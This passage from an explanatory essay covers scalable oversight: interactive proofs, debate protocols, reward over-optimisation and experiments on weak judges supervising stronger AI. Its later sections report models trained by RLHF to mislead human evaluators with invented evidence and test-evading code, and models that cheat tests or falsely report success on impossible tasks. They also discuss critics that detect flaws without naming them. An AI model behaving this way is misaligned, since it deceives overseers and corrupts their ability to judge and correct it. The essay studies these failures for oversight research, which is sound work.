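In a sense, a good producer always provides a good judge, but that judge is the producer itself. This classifier uses all of the model's knowledge, and people can rely on it only if they trust the model's probabilities. It is also tested on random errors, which are usually much easier to reject than errors that somebody has chosen because they look right.

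A judge can check an answer by redoing the task only if they have enough time to solve the problem. Theorists have proved, without relying on any conjecture, that computers can solve more problems when they have enough extra time. For instance, some problems can be solved in time proportional to $n^3$ but not in time proportional to $n^2$. A judge limited to $n^2$ time cannot redo the work for these problems, and the proof doesn't provide another way to check the answers. Judges face the same limitation when they supervise a system that outperforms them, so supervision needs results about judges who are weaker than the system producing the answers.

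### What a weak judge can learn by asking questions

Complexity theorists have proved strong results about weak verifiers. An *interactive proof* is a conversation in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. An honest prover should be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover should have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

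A colour-blind judge holds two balls that look identical to him, and a producer claims that one is red and the other green. The judge puts his hands behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. A producer who can see the difference always answers correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the producer can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the judge can be confident that the balls differ, even though he cannot see the difference himself.

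In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that a verifier limited to polynomial time can check the answer to any problem in *PSPACE* by questioning a single prover. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and co-NP, so it covers claims that no flaw exists. It also includes questions such as which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex.

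The proof turns logic into arithmetic. If true is 1 and false is 0, "x and y" becomes $x \times y$, and "not x" becomes $1 - x$. These expressions can also be evaluated at numbers that have no logical meaning, such as $x = 5$ and $y = 12$. The verifier asks about such points, chosen at random, and a prover who has lied about the original question almost always gives inconsistent answers there.

So a verifier can check work far beyond what they could do themselves, without trusting the prover. But the theorem assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power and that the verifier has the whole problem written out as a formula. It is much harder to use when part of the problem is a question such as whether a contract clause is fair.

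### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in a 2018 paper, *AI Safety via Debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides which one won. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE this way if both debaters play as well as possible.

Suppose one debater gives the wrong result for a computation with $10^{15}$ steps. The other debater asks what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If the answer is false, the mistake must be in the first half of the computation, and if it is true, the mistake must be in the second half. The debaters then repeat the process on the half that contains the mistake. After 50 rounds only one step is in dispute, so the judge follows 50 claims and checks one step instead of checking all $10^{15}$.

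*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to real work. One AI system writes a large change to a program and a second reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the calculation to defend it, and the reviewer objects to one step, which calls a library function. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the program uses a different version of the library. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

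Debate also deals with claims that no flaw exists, which have no short witness in general. The debater who claims that a program is sound doesn't need to prove it, because the opponent can refute the claim by naming a flaw. As with the AI critics that Christiano proposed, the opponent's failure to name a flaw is evidence that the program is sound only if the opponent is able and willing to find flaws.

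The theorem therefore depends on assumptions about the debaters. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that using debate in AI safety requires two systems with the right incentives and the same abilities, one of which must be truthful. Irving and colleagues had already pointed out that debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in a given setting. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, object that requiring a truthful debater amounts to assuming that one of the powerful systems is on the judge's side, whereas supervision matters most when nobody knows which systems to trust.

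### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also exploit the rules by breaking a false claim into many smaller ones. The honest debater then knows that at least one of them is false but can't tell which. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020.

The standard example uses prime numbers. A quick statistical test shows whether a large number is prime. If the number is composite (has smaller factors), each run of the test with a random number misses this at most a quarter of the time, so 20 runs leave a chance of error below one in a trillion. But the test does not reveal the factors. Suppose the debaters are discussing a number with 2048 binary digits that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. The honest debater knows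 from the test that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which.

Each time the honest debater guesses, the debate continues with a smaller range. Reaching a single candidate takes about 1,000 rounds, and the probability of guessing correctly every time is about $2^{-1000}$. The debate almost certainly ends on a number that is not a factor, so the judge confirms this and the liar wins. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this kind of obfuscation also emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments.

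Leike answers in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that people can learn how the statistical test works and accept its result as sufficient evidence. In a debate, the honest side could ignore the list of ranges and show the judge one failed run of the test, a short witness that the number is composite. This answers the example well because mathematicians discovered a second way to settle the question. Leike recognises that other cases may have no such evidence, and he would reject the work in those cases.

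He also concedes that recursive reward modeling won't work well on tasks that are no easier to judge than to do. So obfuscated arguments refute his plan only if alignment research itself contains many such tasks, and complexity theory can't determine whether it does.

### Two attempts to repair debate

In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power. They avoided obfuscation by requiring the debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent can then point to a wrong step, and the judge only has to check the disputed step.

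The drawback is the length of the argument. In the programming example, the author would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable objection beforehand. The judge reads very little of this, but somebody has to write all of it, which excludes work the author can't fully explain.

Prover-estimator debate (2025) allows short arguments again but changes the opponent's job. One system, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true, without having to say which is false. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

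Suppose Alice claims that a semiprime is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each contains no factor, though one of them does. Neither she nor Bob knows which one, so Bob gives each claim a 99.9% probability of being true, and Alice can't pick out an estimate that is badly wrong. Her argument needs all 1,000 claims to be true, but Bob's estimates imply that about one is false, so he can defeat the argument without finding the factor.

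Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, using not much more computing power than she does. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. This works only when Alice's strategy is already fixed. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If the number really is prime, all 1,000 of Alice's claims are true, but Bob's estimates of 99.9% are each wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point. Alice would gain little by challenging them, so she would lose with this argument even though she is honest. The theorem therefore assumes that she can find at least one *stable* argument, whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. In the programming example, she might supply overlapping tests,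 so that the code is still likely to work even if Bob doubts some of them.

Bob can still defeat false claims when no stable argument exists, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. They add that people should distrust arguments that depend on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements. This seems right, but it may exclude important cases. For example, an argument that a system is safe might depend on 1,000 components all working, in which case small doubts about each are enough to make the conclusion doubtful.

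The main result covers problems for which both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a person could help check in a reasonable time, even if the proofs are too long for anyone to read in full. A claim that no flaw exists is covered only if it has such a proof. Even short formal arguments by experts can contain mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct the main theorem because an earlier version defined stability incorrectly, an error that three of the paper's six authors found and fixed.

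### When correctness depends on people or experiments

The theory of debate must also account for questions that only a person or an experiment can answer. Complexity theorists represent the source of these answers as an *oracle*, whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The oracle might be a doctor's judgement, a laboratory test or a web search. In the mathematics, its answers are correct by definition. A theorem about a protocol therefore shows that the verdict matches what people would conclude if they answered every question in the computation, but not that their conclusion would be right.

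The proof that IP = PSPACE does not carry over to computations that consult an oracle, such as a lawyer who judges whether a clause is fair. The proof treats true/false variables as numbers, so the verifier needs answers at points such as $x = 5$, which the lawyer cannot give. Debate avoids this problem because the debaters narrow their disagreement to one real question, which the judge puts to the lawyer. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute holds that a result about interactive proofs must work with any oracle to be relevant to AI safety.

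No protocol with a single untrusted prover can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. A 2025 theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which follows older results of the same kind, rules this out even if the verifier can ask the prover questions and the prover has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues explain that if the result depends on every oracle answer being right, and the answers have no pattern, the verifier has to check them all.

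An AI system might claim that a contract with 1,000 clauses is acceptable, meaning that a lawyer would approve every clause. If one clause is bad, a judge who shows the lawyer 50 clauses at random has a 95% chance of missing it, and nothing the system says about the other clauses can replace the lawyer's opinion. An honest opponent could point to the bad clause, and the lawyer would have to read only that one. Researchers have found other ways around the theorem, and each requires its own assumption.

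Chen and colleagues assume that the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change. To fake the result, a prover must then falsify more than that share of the answers. If that share is 10%, checking 44 answers at random catches the prover more than 99% of the time, whether there are 1,000 answers or a million. The protocol is more complicated when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the prover could adjust its answers as it goes. The prover therefore has to commit at the start to checksums, which are short numerical summaries of its answers.

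Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers isn't very meaningful. They suggest achieving it by asking several people each question and taking the majority view. This protects against random slips but does not help much with a single bad clause. If five lawyers read each of the 1,000 clauses, changing the verdict on one clause takes only three of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06%. A judge checking answers at random would need about 7,700 checks, more than the total number of answers, to be 99% sure of finding at least one of those three. The robustness assumption therefore excludes many of the cases that worry people most, such as one backdoor in a large program.

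For oracles with a simple mathematical structure, the protocol of Chen and colleagues does not require robustness and needs to ask the oracle only one question. Their example is a database that the protocol rewrites as a polynomial, which makes it possible again to ask about meaningless points. Human judgement has no known structure of this kind.

Guan and colleagues also assume robustness, but they reduce the work of checking by using something judges can do with AI systems and not with people. A developer can save a model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no memory of the first.

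They tested the protocol on computations that put up to 67 million questions to a simple program that classifies images of handwritten digits, which stood in for the human judge. Their verifier asked that program a median of about 76 questions. The saving in computing time was smaller. The verifier was faster than doing the computation directly only above about seven million questions, and it took an eighth of the time for the largest computation. If judges are expensive, asking them fewer questions matters much more than saving computing time. The method fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the developer does not also restore, which AI agents with access to files or the internet may be able to do.

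*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives a protocol that requires neither an honest opponent nor robustness. Whoever answers the questions signs each answer with a digital signature that nobody else can forge. The AI system collects the signed answers and gives the judge a short cryptographic proof that it has all of them and that they lead to its conclusion. The judge can check this proof quickly without asking any questions.

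The signatures also make it possible to check a result without seeing the private data behind it. For example, an employer may want to confirm that an AI system has correctly declared an employee fit to work at heights, without seeing the medical records. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no protocol can do this for every computation that depends on an ordinary oracle, whose answers are unsigned, even if the checking may take a long time. Adding an opponent in a debate does not make it possible either.

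This protocol replaces trust in the AI system with trust in the signer, who must sign only genuine answers and keep the key secret. It also doesn't reduce the number of answers needed. If approving the contract requires a lawyer's opinion on 1,000 clauses, the lawyer still has to give and sign all 1,000, and only the person who checks the result afterwards saves time. The protocol is therefore most useful where answers are easy to obtain but hard to trust, such as the results of automated laboratory tests. It doesn't relieve a shortage of people able to judge the work.

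## Judging outputs that were trained to pass, with and without AI help

Theorists' protocols still depend on people who can judge individual questions well. A judge's record on ordinary outputs may overstate how well they judge outputs trained to win their approval. An output can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so overrated outputs are more common among the highest-scoring outputs than among outputs in general.

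### Picking the best of many outputs

The simplest kind of optimisation pressure is to generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that true quality and the judge's scores both follow a bell curve (strictly, that they are jointly normal) and have a correlation of $r$. A correlation of 1 means that the scores track quality perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated to it. Let $G$ be an output's true quality and $P$ its score, both in standard deviations from the average. Then

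$$G = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ stands for everything about the output's quality that the score misses. $Z$ averages zero and is independent of $P$. Someone who picks the highest score looks only at the scores, so the choice reveals nothing about $Z$, which still averages zero for the chosen output. The expected quality of the choice is therefore $r$ times its expected score:

$$E[G_{\text{chosen}}] = r \times E[\max(P_1, \dots, P_N)]$$

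The highest of 100 scores averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If $r$ is 0.5, the chosen output looks 2.5 standard deviations better than average but is only 1.25 better.

| Outputs to choose from | How good the choice looks | How good it is, if $r$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but the more outputs there are to choose from, the more the judge overrates the winner. Choosing from more outputs still helps, but it is an inefficient substitute for a better judge. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 would have to pick from about two million outputs to do as well as a perfect judge who picks from 100. This matters for Leike's suggestion that automated researchers could make up for poor research taste by trying many ideas and filtering the results.

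Reddy and Karmakar (2026) prove this formula in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* and confirm it in simulations, but they find that it predicts badly when the bell-curve assumption fails. In one test, the judge's scores for short programs had a correlation of about 0.5 with true quality. Its choices from 4,096 candidates were about 32% as good as a perfect judge's, well below the 50% that the formula predicts. In another test, language models scored code without running it. Their scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with quality, yet their choices from 32 candidates were 74% as good as a perfect judge's, because they ranked the best candidates fairly well. So a judge's average accuracy on ordinary outputs can overstate or understate how well it chooses, which depends on whether it is right about the outputs near the top.

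### When a higher score means worse work

In practice, more selection can make the chosen output worse, which never happens in the bell-curve model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the score strictly lowers true quality. Over-optimisation is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

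Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, either by picking the best of $N$ answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the scores that the smaller model and the 6-billion-parameter model gave its answers.

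The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. When the researchers picked the best of $N$ answers, the true score followed the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they started, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Someone who optimises twice as far as they should therefore loses the whole gain. The researchers worked out this curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it also held when they later picked from 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the curve is $R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$.

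Random error in the scores cannot explain the fall, because in the bell-curve model it only slows the improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and optimisation then produces answers so long that the extra length makes them worse.

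Gao and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging for people who want weak judges to supervise strong producers. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the true score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the same reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion did. But Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they did not think either model could deliberately manipulate the reward model. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

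The usual remedies helped less than one might expect. Penalising the language model for drifting from its starting point had the same effect as stopping training early, though this may have depended on the set-up. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should reduce the part of the loss that makes the true score fall but, by the paper's calculation, does not reduce the part that comes from selecting for random error.

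The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. The same kind of curve fitted the results, and less capable models relied more on simple features such as length.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the judge is right by definition, so all of the loss comes from the smaller model's imperfect copy of the judge. When people supply the labels, their mistakes add to the loss.

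True quality does not always fall when a judge has more candidates to choose from. Reddy and Karmakar had a simple learned judge choose among small programs built from a set of six instructions. The quality of its choices peaked at about 512 candidates and then dropped sharply. With a larger set of instructions, the simple judge's results levelled off without a significant fall, and a stronger judge's results kept improving up to 4,096 candidates, the most they tried.

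They found something similar when language models were the judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote up to 48 solutions to each programming problem, two models judged the solutions by reading them, and tests determined which ones worked. On one benchmark, the choices of the weaker judge, also Haiku 4.5, were 84% as good as a perfect judge's when it had two candidates and 73% as good when it had 32. The figures for the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, were 86% and 82%, a drop that could be due to chance. This suggests that a better judge's choices hold up better as the number of candidates grows. But the stronger judge was more capable than the model that wrote the solutions, whereas people supervising advanced AI would be less capable than the AI.

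One way to improve a judge is to check the outputs it rates highest. In the six-instruction experiment, 150 checks on programs the judge picked improved it more than 1,500 checks on random programs, because the judge's worst errors were among its picks. The advantage disappeared on real code, apparently because the judge used there was so weak that checking its picks improved it little. The method also requires a way to tell whether a pick was good, which supervisors lack on the hardest tasks.

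### People judging answers trained to please them

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes real people worse at judging its outputs. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), answered a two-choice question about it, and argued for its answer. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem from a coding benchmark.

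The researchers did not ask the models to deceive anyone. For the question task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from a public website that compares chatbots. For programming, they saw that their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

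The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers to the questions and 10 students with programming experience to judge the code. Evaluators spent up to three minutes on each question and up to ten on each program. They could consult the passage or run the program on tests of their own. The researchers paid them more when they were right and did not tell them whether an output came from the model before or after training.

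| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from website votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the first reward, the evaluators' error rate on the questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

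The evaluators did not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the models were trained than before. Most of them got worse at judging the outputs, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. Reinforcement learning itself was not the cause either. When the researchers rewarded the models for being right, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

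The trained models' wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence, quotations chosen to suit the answer, and arguments that stayed consistent. Their wrong programs were harder to read and avoided the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Some passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of these passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

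A tool that reads a model's internal activity did little better than guessing on the models of Wen and colleagues, though it had detected sabotaged code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it. Leike's proposed check, which relies on a deliberately deceptive model, could have the same weakness.

The study is limited evidence about advanced AI. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and three minutes is too short to read the passage through. Christiano thought that fooling the judge is easier than doing good work when evaluations are short, but that good work soon becomes easier when evaluations are long and critics point out flaws. The results from Wen and colleagues support the first claim, but they did not test the second. Short evaluations are still relevant, because developers collect much of their feedback from people who spend only a minute or so on each answer.

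In the earlier example, 10% of all outputs were right, compared with 68% of those the judge accepted. When the judge accepted half of the wrong outputs instead of 5%, the share of accepted outputs that were right fell to 17%, and the number accepted out of 1,000 rose from 140 to 545. A developer who watched only the approval rate would conclude that the producer had become almost four times as good, although still only 10% of its outputs were right. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few examples themselves might not notice, since they are human and can be misled too.

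### Models that report success

Developers have measured some of these failures in models from 2026. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, published in May, cites their figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples.

Impossible tasks make such behaviour easy to count, because every report of success must be false. They are unusual, so these rates don't show how often the models cheat on ordinary work, but the rates do suggest what happens as tasks get harder. Suppose that a user sets 1,000 tasks, and that a model completes the ones it can do and falsely reports success on 29% of the ones it can't. If half of the tasks are too hard for it, it reports 645 successes, of which 145, or 22%, are false. If 90% are too hard, it reports 361 successes,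 of which 261, or 72%, are false, even though it falsely reports success on the same share of the tasks it fails. A judge who learnt to trust its reports on easy tasks would be wrong to believe most of its reports of success on the harder set.

### Persuasion by AI

A producer that can explain its work can also try to persuade the judge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

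The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points further. The debaters then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them. The coaching raised their score only slightly, and they still trailed by 4.1 points.

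The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they gave. They wrote 294 words per reply on average, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

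In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave about 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser and about 21 pence more after talking to an AI system.

These experiments measured agreement and giving, not whether people could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Policy positions mostly have no agreed right answer, the participants were not trying to catch mistakes, and nobody argued the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore don't show that an AI system could persuade a careful reviewer to approve a bad program. But their findings are a reason to expect that a judge who hears only the producer's explanation will give too much weight to how much information it contains.

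They also suggest a simple precaution: limiting how much a producer can write in its own defence. When the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop is somewhat reassuring for politics but less so for training, because a developer uses the judge's verdict soon after the judge gives it.

### Critics that help the judge

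AI systems can also help the judge, for instance by pointing out flaws that the judge then confirms. William Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2022 with people judging summaries written by a model, summaries written by people, and summaries in which people had planted a subtle flaw. The judges found more flaws in all three kinds when they could read a model's criticisms. Leike, who described the results in his talk on supervising hard tasks, called the effect fairly subtle and hoped that later work would produce a stronger one.

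A critic that finds more flaws does not necessarily improve a judge's decisions, because it can also invent problems. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that earlier research found critics of summaries and code useful but prone to inventing problems. They also cite a finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models wrote work that was harder to criticise but were also better critics. The judge keeps up if criticism improves faster than work becomes harder to criticise, but if it improves more slowly, judging gets worse with each generation of models even though the critics get better.

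Leike recommended a way to measure whether AI help works on realistic tasks that have no answer key. Researchers take an answer that a model gave to a real user, insert a flaw, and show each judge either the original or the altered version. Half of the judges have AI help, and the researchers compare how many judges in each group find the flaw. However, an AI assistant might detect signs of the alteration without identifying what is wrong. Flaws that people insert on purpose may also be easier to find than the ones a model produces.

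A critic might also detect a flaw without reporting it. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by comparing how many flaws a model detects with how many it can name. Suppose they have 100 summaries with known flaws and 100 without. When they ask the model whether each summary is flawed, it answers yes for 80 of the flawed summaries and 10 of the sound ones. When they ask it to describe what is wrong, it names a real flaw in only 50. This leaves about 30 summaries where the model detects a flaw but doesn't name it. Its answers for these are some evidence of a flaw, but they give the judge nothing specific to confirm.

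The gap measures how much of a model's knowledge does not reach the judge, but it doesn't explain why. The model may be unable to put the flaw into words, its training may have rewarded agreeable answers, or it may be withholding what it knows. The gap is also only a minimum, because a model that concealed flaws in both tests would have no gap. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if researchers have other reasons to trust the model's yes-or-no answers.

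### When debate helps the judge

Debate gives the judge a critic that wins by reporting flaws. The theorems about debate assume that both sides play as well as possible. In experiments with real models and judges, the results vary with the conditions.

Much of debate's early success depended on the debaters having information that the judge did not. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the history in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not make people better at answering questions about long passages. In 2023 and 2024, debaters could read a passage that was hidden from the judge, and judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found that weaker judges did better when the debaters had been selected for persuasiveness, as long as there was one on each side. But when Kenton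 and colleagues (2024) tried debate on tasks where the judge could see everything, judges did not consistently do better than when they answered the question themselves.

Some of the early benefit therefore came from debaters quoting text that the judge had not seen. This is still useful for supervision, because a person who has no time to read a million lines of code is in much the same position as that judge, and a debater can point to the line that matters. It is less useful when the judge can see the whole argument but doesn't understand it.

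Debate's advantage also depends on what it is compared with. In many experiments, the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges did worse with such an adviser than with a debate, and that many of the human judges' errors happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. It is harder for debate to outperform an adviser that can argue for the answer it believes.

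Elasky and colleagues used this harder comparison. One model solved a problem and defended its solution, and in the debate version another copy of that model agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, so the researchers knew which solutions were right. They scored each judge by averaging how well it identified right solutions and how well it identified wrong ones.

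| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |

Where debate helped, the judges' approval rate for wrong solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower, and they rejected hardly any more of the right ones. Reducing wrong approvals matters most in training, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model that wrote it to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

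In the two pairs where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less once a critic was involved, and repeated its opinion as if it were evidence. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic can recognise errors better than the judge can, and if the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions failed in the same pairs, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more. A developer could measure both before relying on a critic.

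Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference. This is surprising, because the theorems rely on many rounds in which the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small question. In this experiment, the judges mostly needed someone to point out a counterexample. The result is good evidence that AI critics help, but it provides little evidence about whether long debates could settle questions far beyond the judge.

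Longer exchanges did help when researchers trained models with debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a model as the judge in reinforcement learning. With a deliberately weakened judge, training went worst when only the producer spoke, better when a critic answered, and best when the producer could also reply to the critic. With that reply, the weakened judge led to almost the same final accuracy as the normal judge did without it. The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for longer. However, in another 2026 experiment, cited by Carro and colleagues, training with a weaker judge taught debaters to exploit the judge while also making them more accurate at mathematics.

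Debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some support for this. Models were most persuasive when they defended positions that matched their beliefs. This helps the judge only when the model's beliefs are true, and the advantage might shrink if training rewarded models for winning from either side.

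Fewer experiments have used human judges. The newest is by Carro and colleagues, who recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, one true, then read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic, so that debate could move people towards the truth or away from it.

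With debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages match 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people, and a group that small leaves a margin of error of about ten points either way. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Judges' accuracy on related questions that the debate had not covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could easily be chance.

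Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier because, in groups of similar judges, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong, even though the ones who were right had been more confident. In diverse groups, outnumbered judges who were wrong gave up their answer more often.

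Language model judges gained less from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so there were more right answers for a debate to overturn than wrong ones to correct. The human judges knew much less, so they better represent people supervising a system that outperforms them.

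Carro and colleagues did not train the debaters to persuade their judges. Their results don't show whether people would still improve if the debaters had received the kind of training that made the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study do worse than a coin toss.

The gap in ability between the judge and the system also matters. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. At a fixed gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in all four games as the gap grew.

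## Code and mathematics, where checks are strongest

The evaluators who approved more wrong answers after RLHF had a few minutes each and whatever checks they could think of. Mathematicians and programmers can check answers much better because a computer does a large part of the judging. Code and mathematics come closer than almost any other field to meeting Wei's conditions for a task that is easy to verify, so if judging is reliably easier than producing in any field, it should be in these two.

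### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. The user defines every object, states the theorem, and gives the proof as a series of steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, earlier results or axioms, and Lean rejects the proof if any step does not.

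A Lean proof is a witness that the kernel can check without trusting whoever found it. An AI system can guess and fail thousands of times without making the check less reliable. When the producer is rarely right, most of the work an imperfect human judge accepts will be wrong. But a proof checker accepts practically no invalid proofs, so nearly everything it accepts is valid even if the producer succeeds once in a million attempts.

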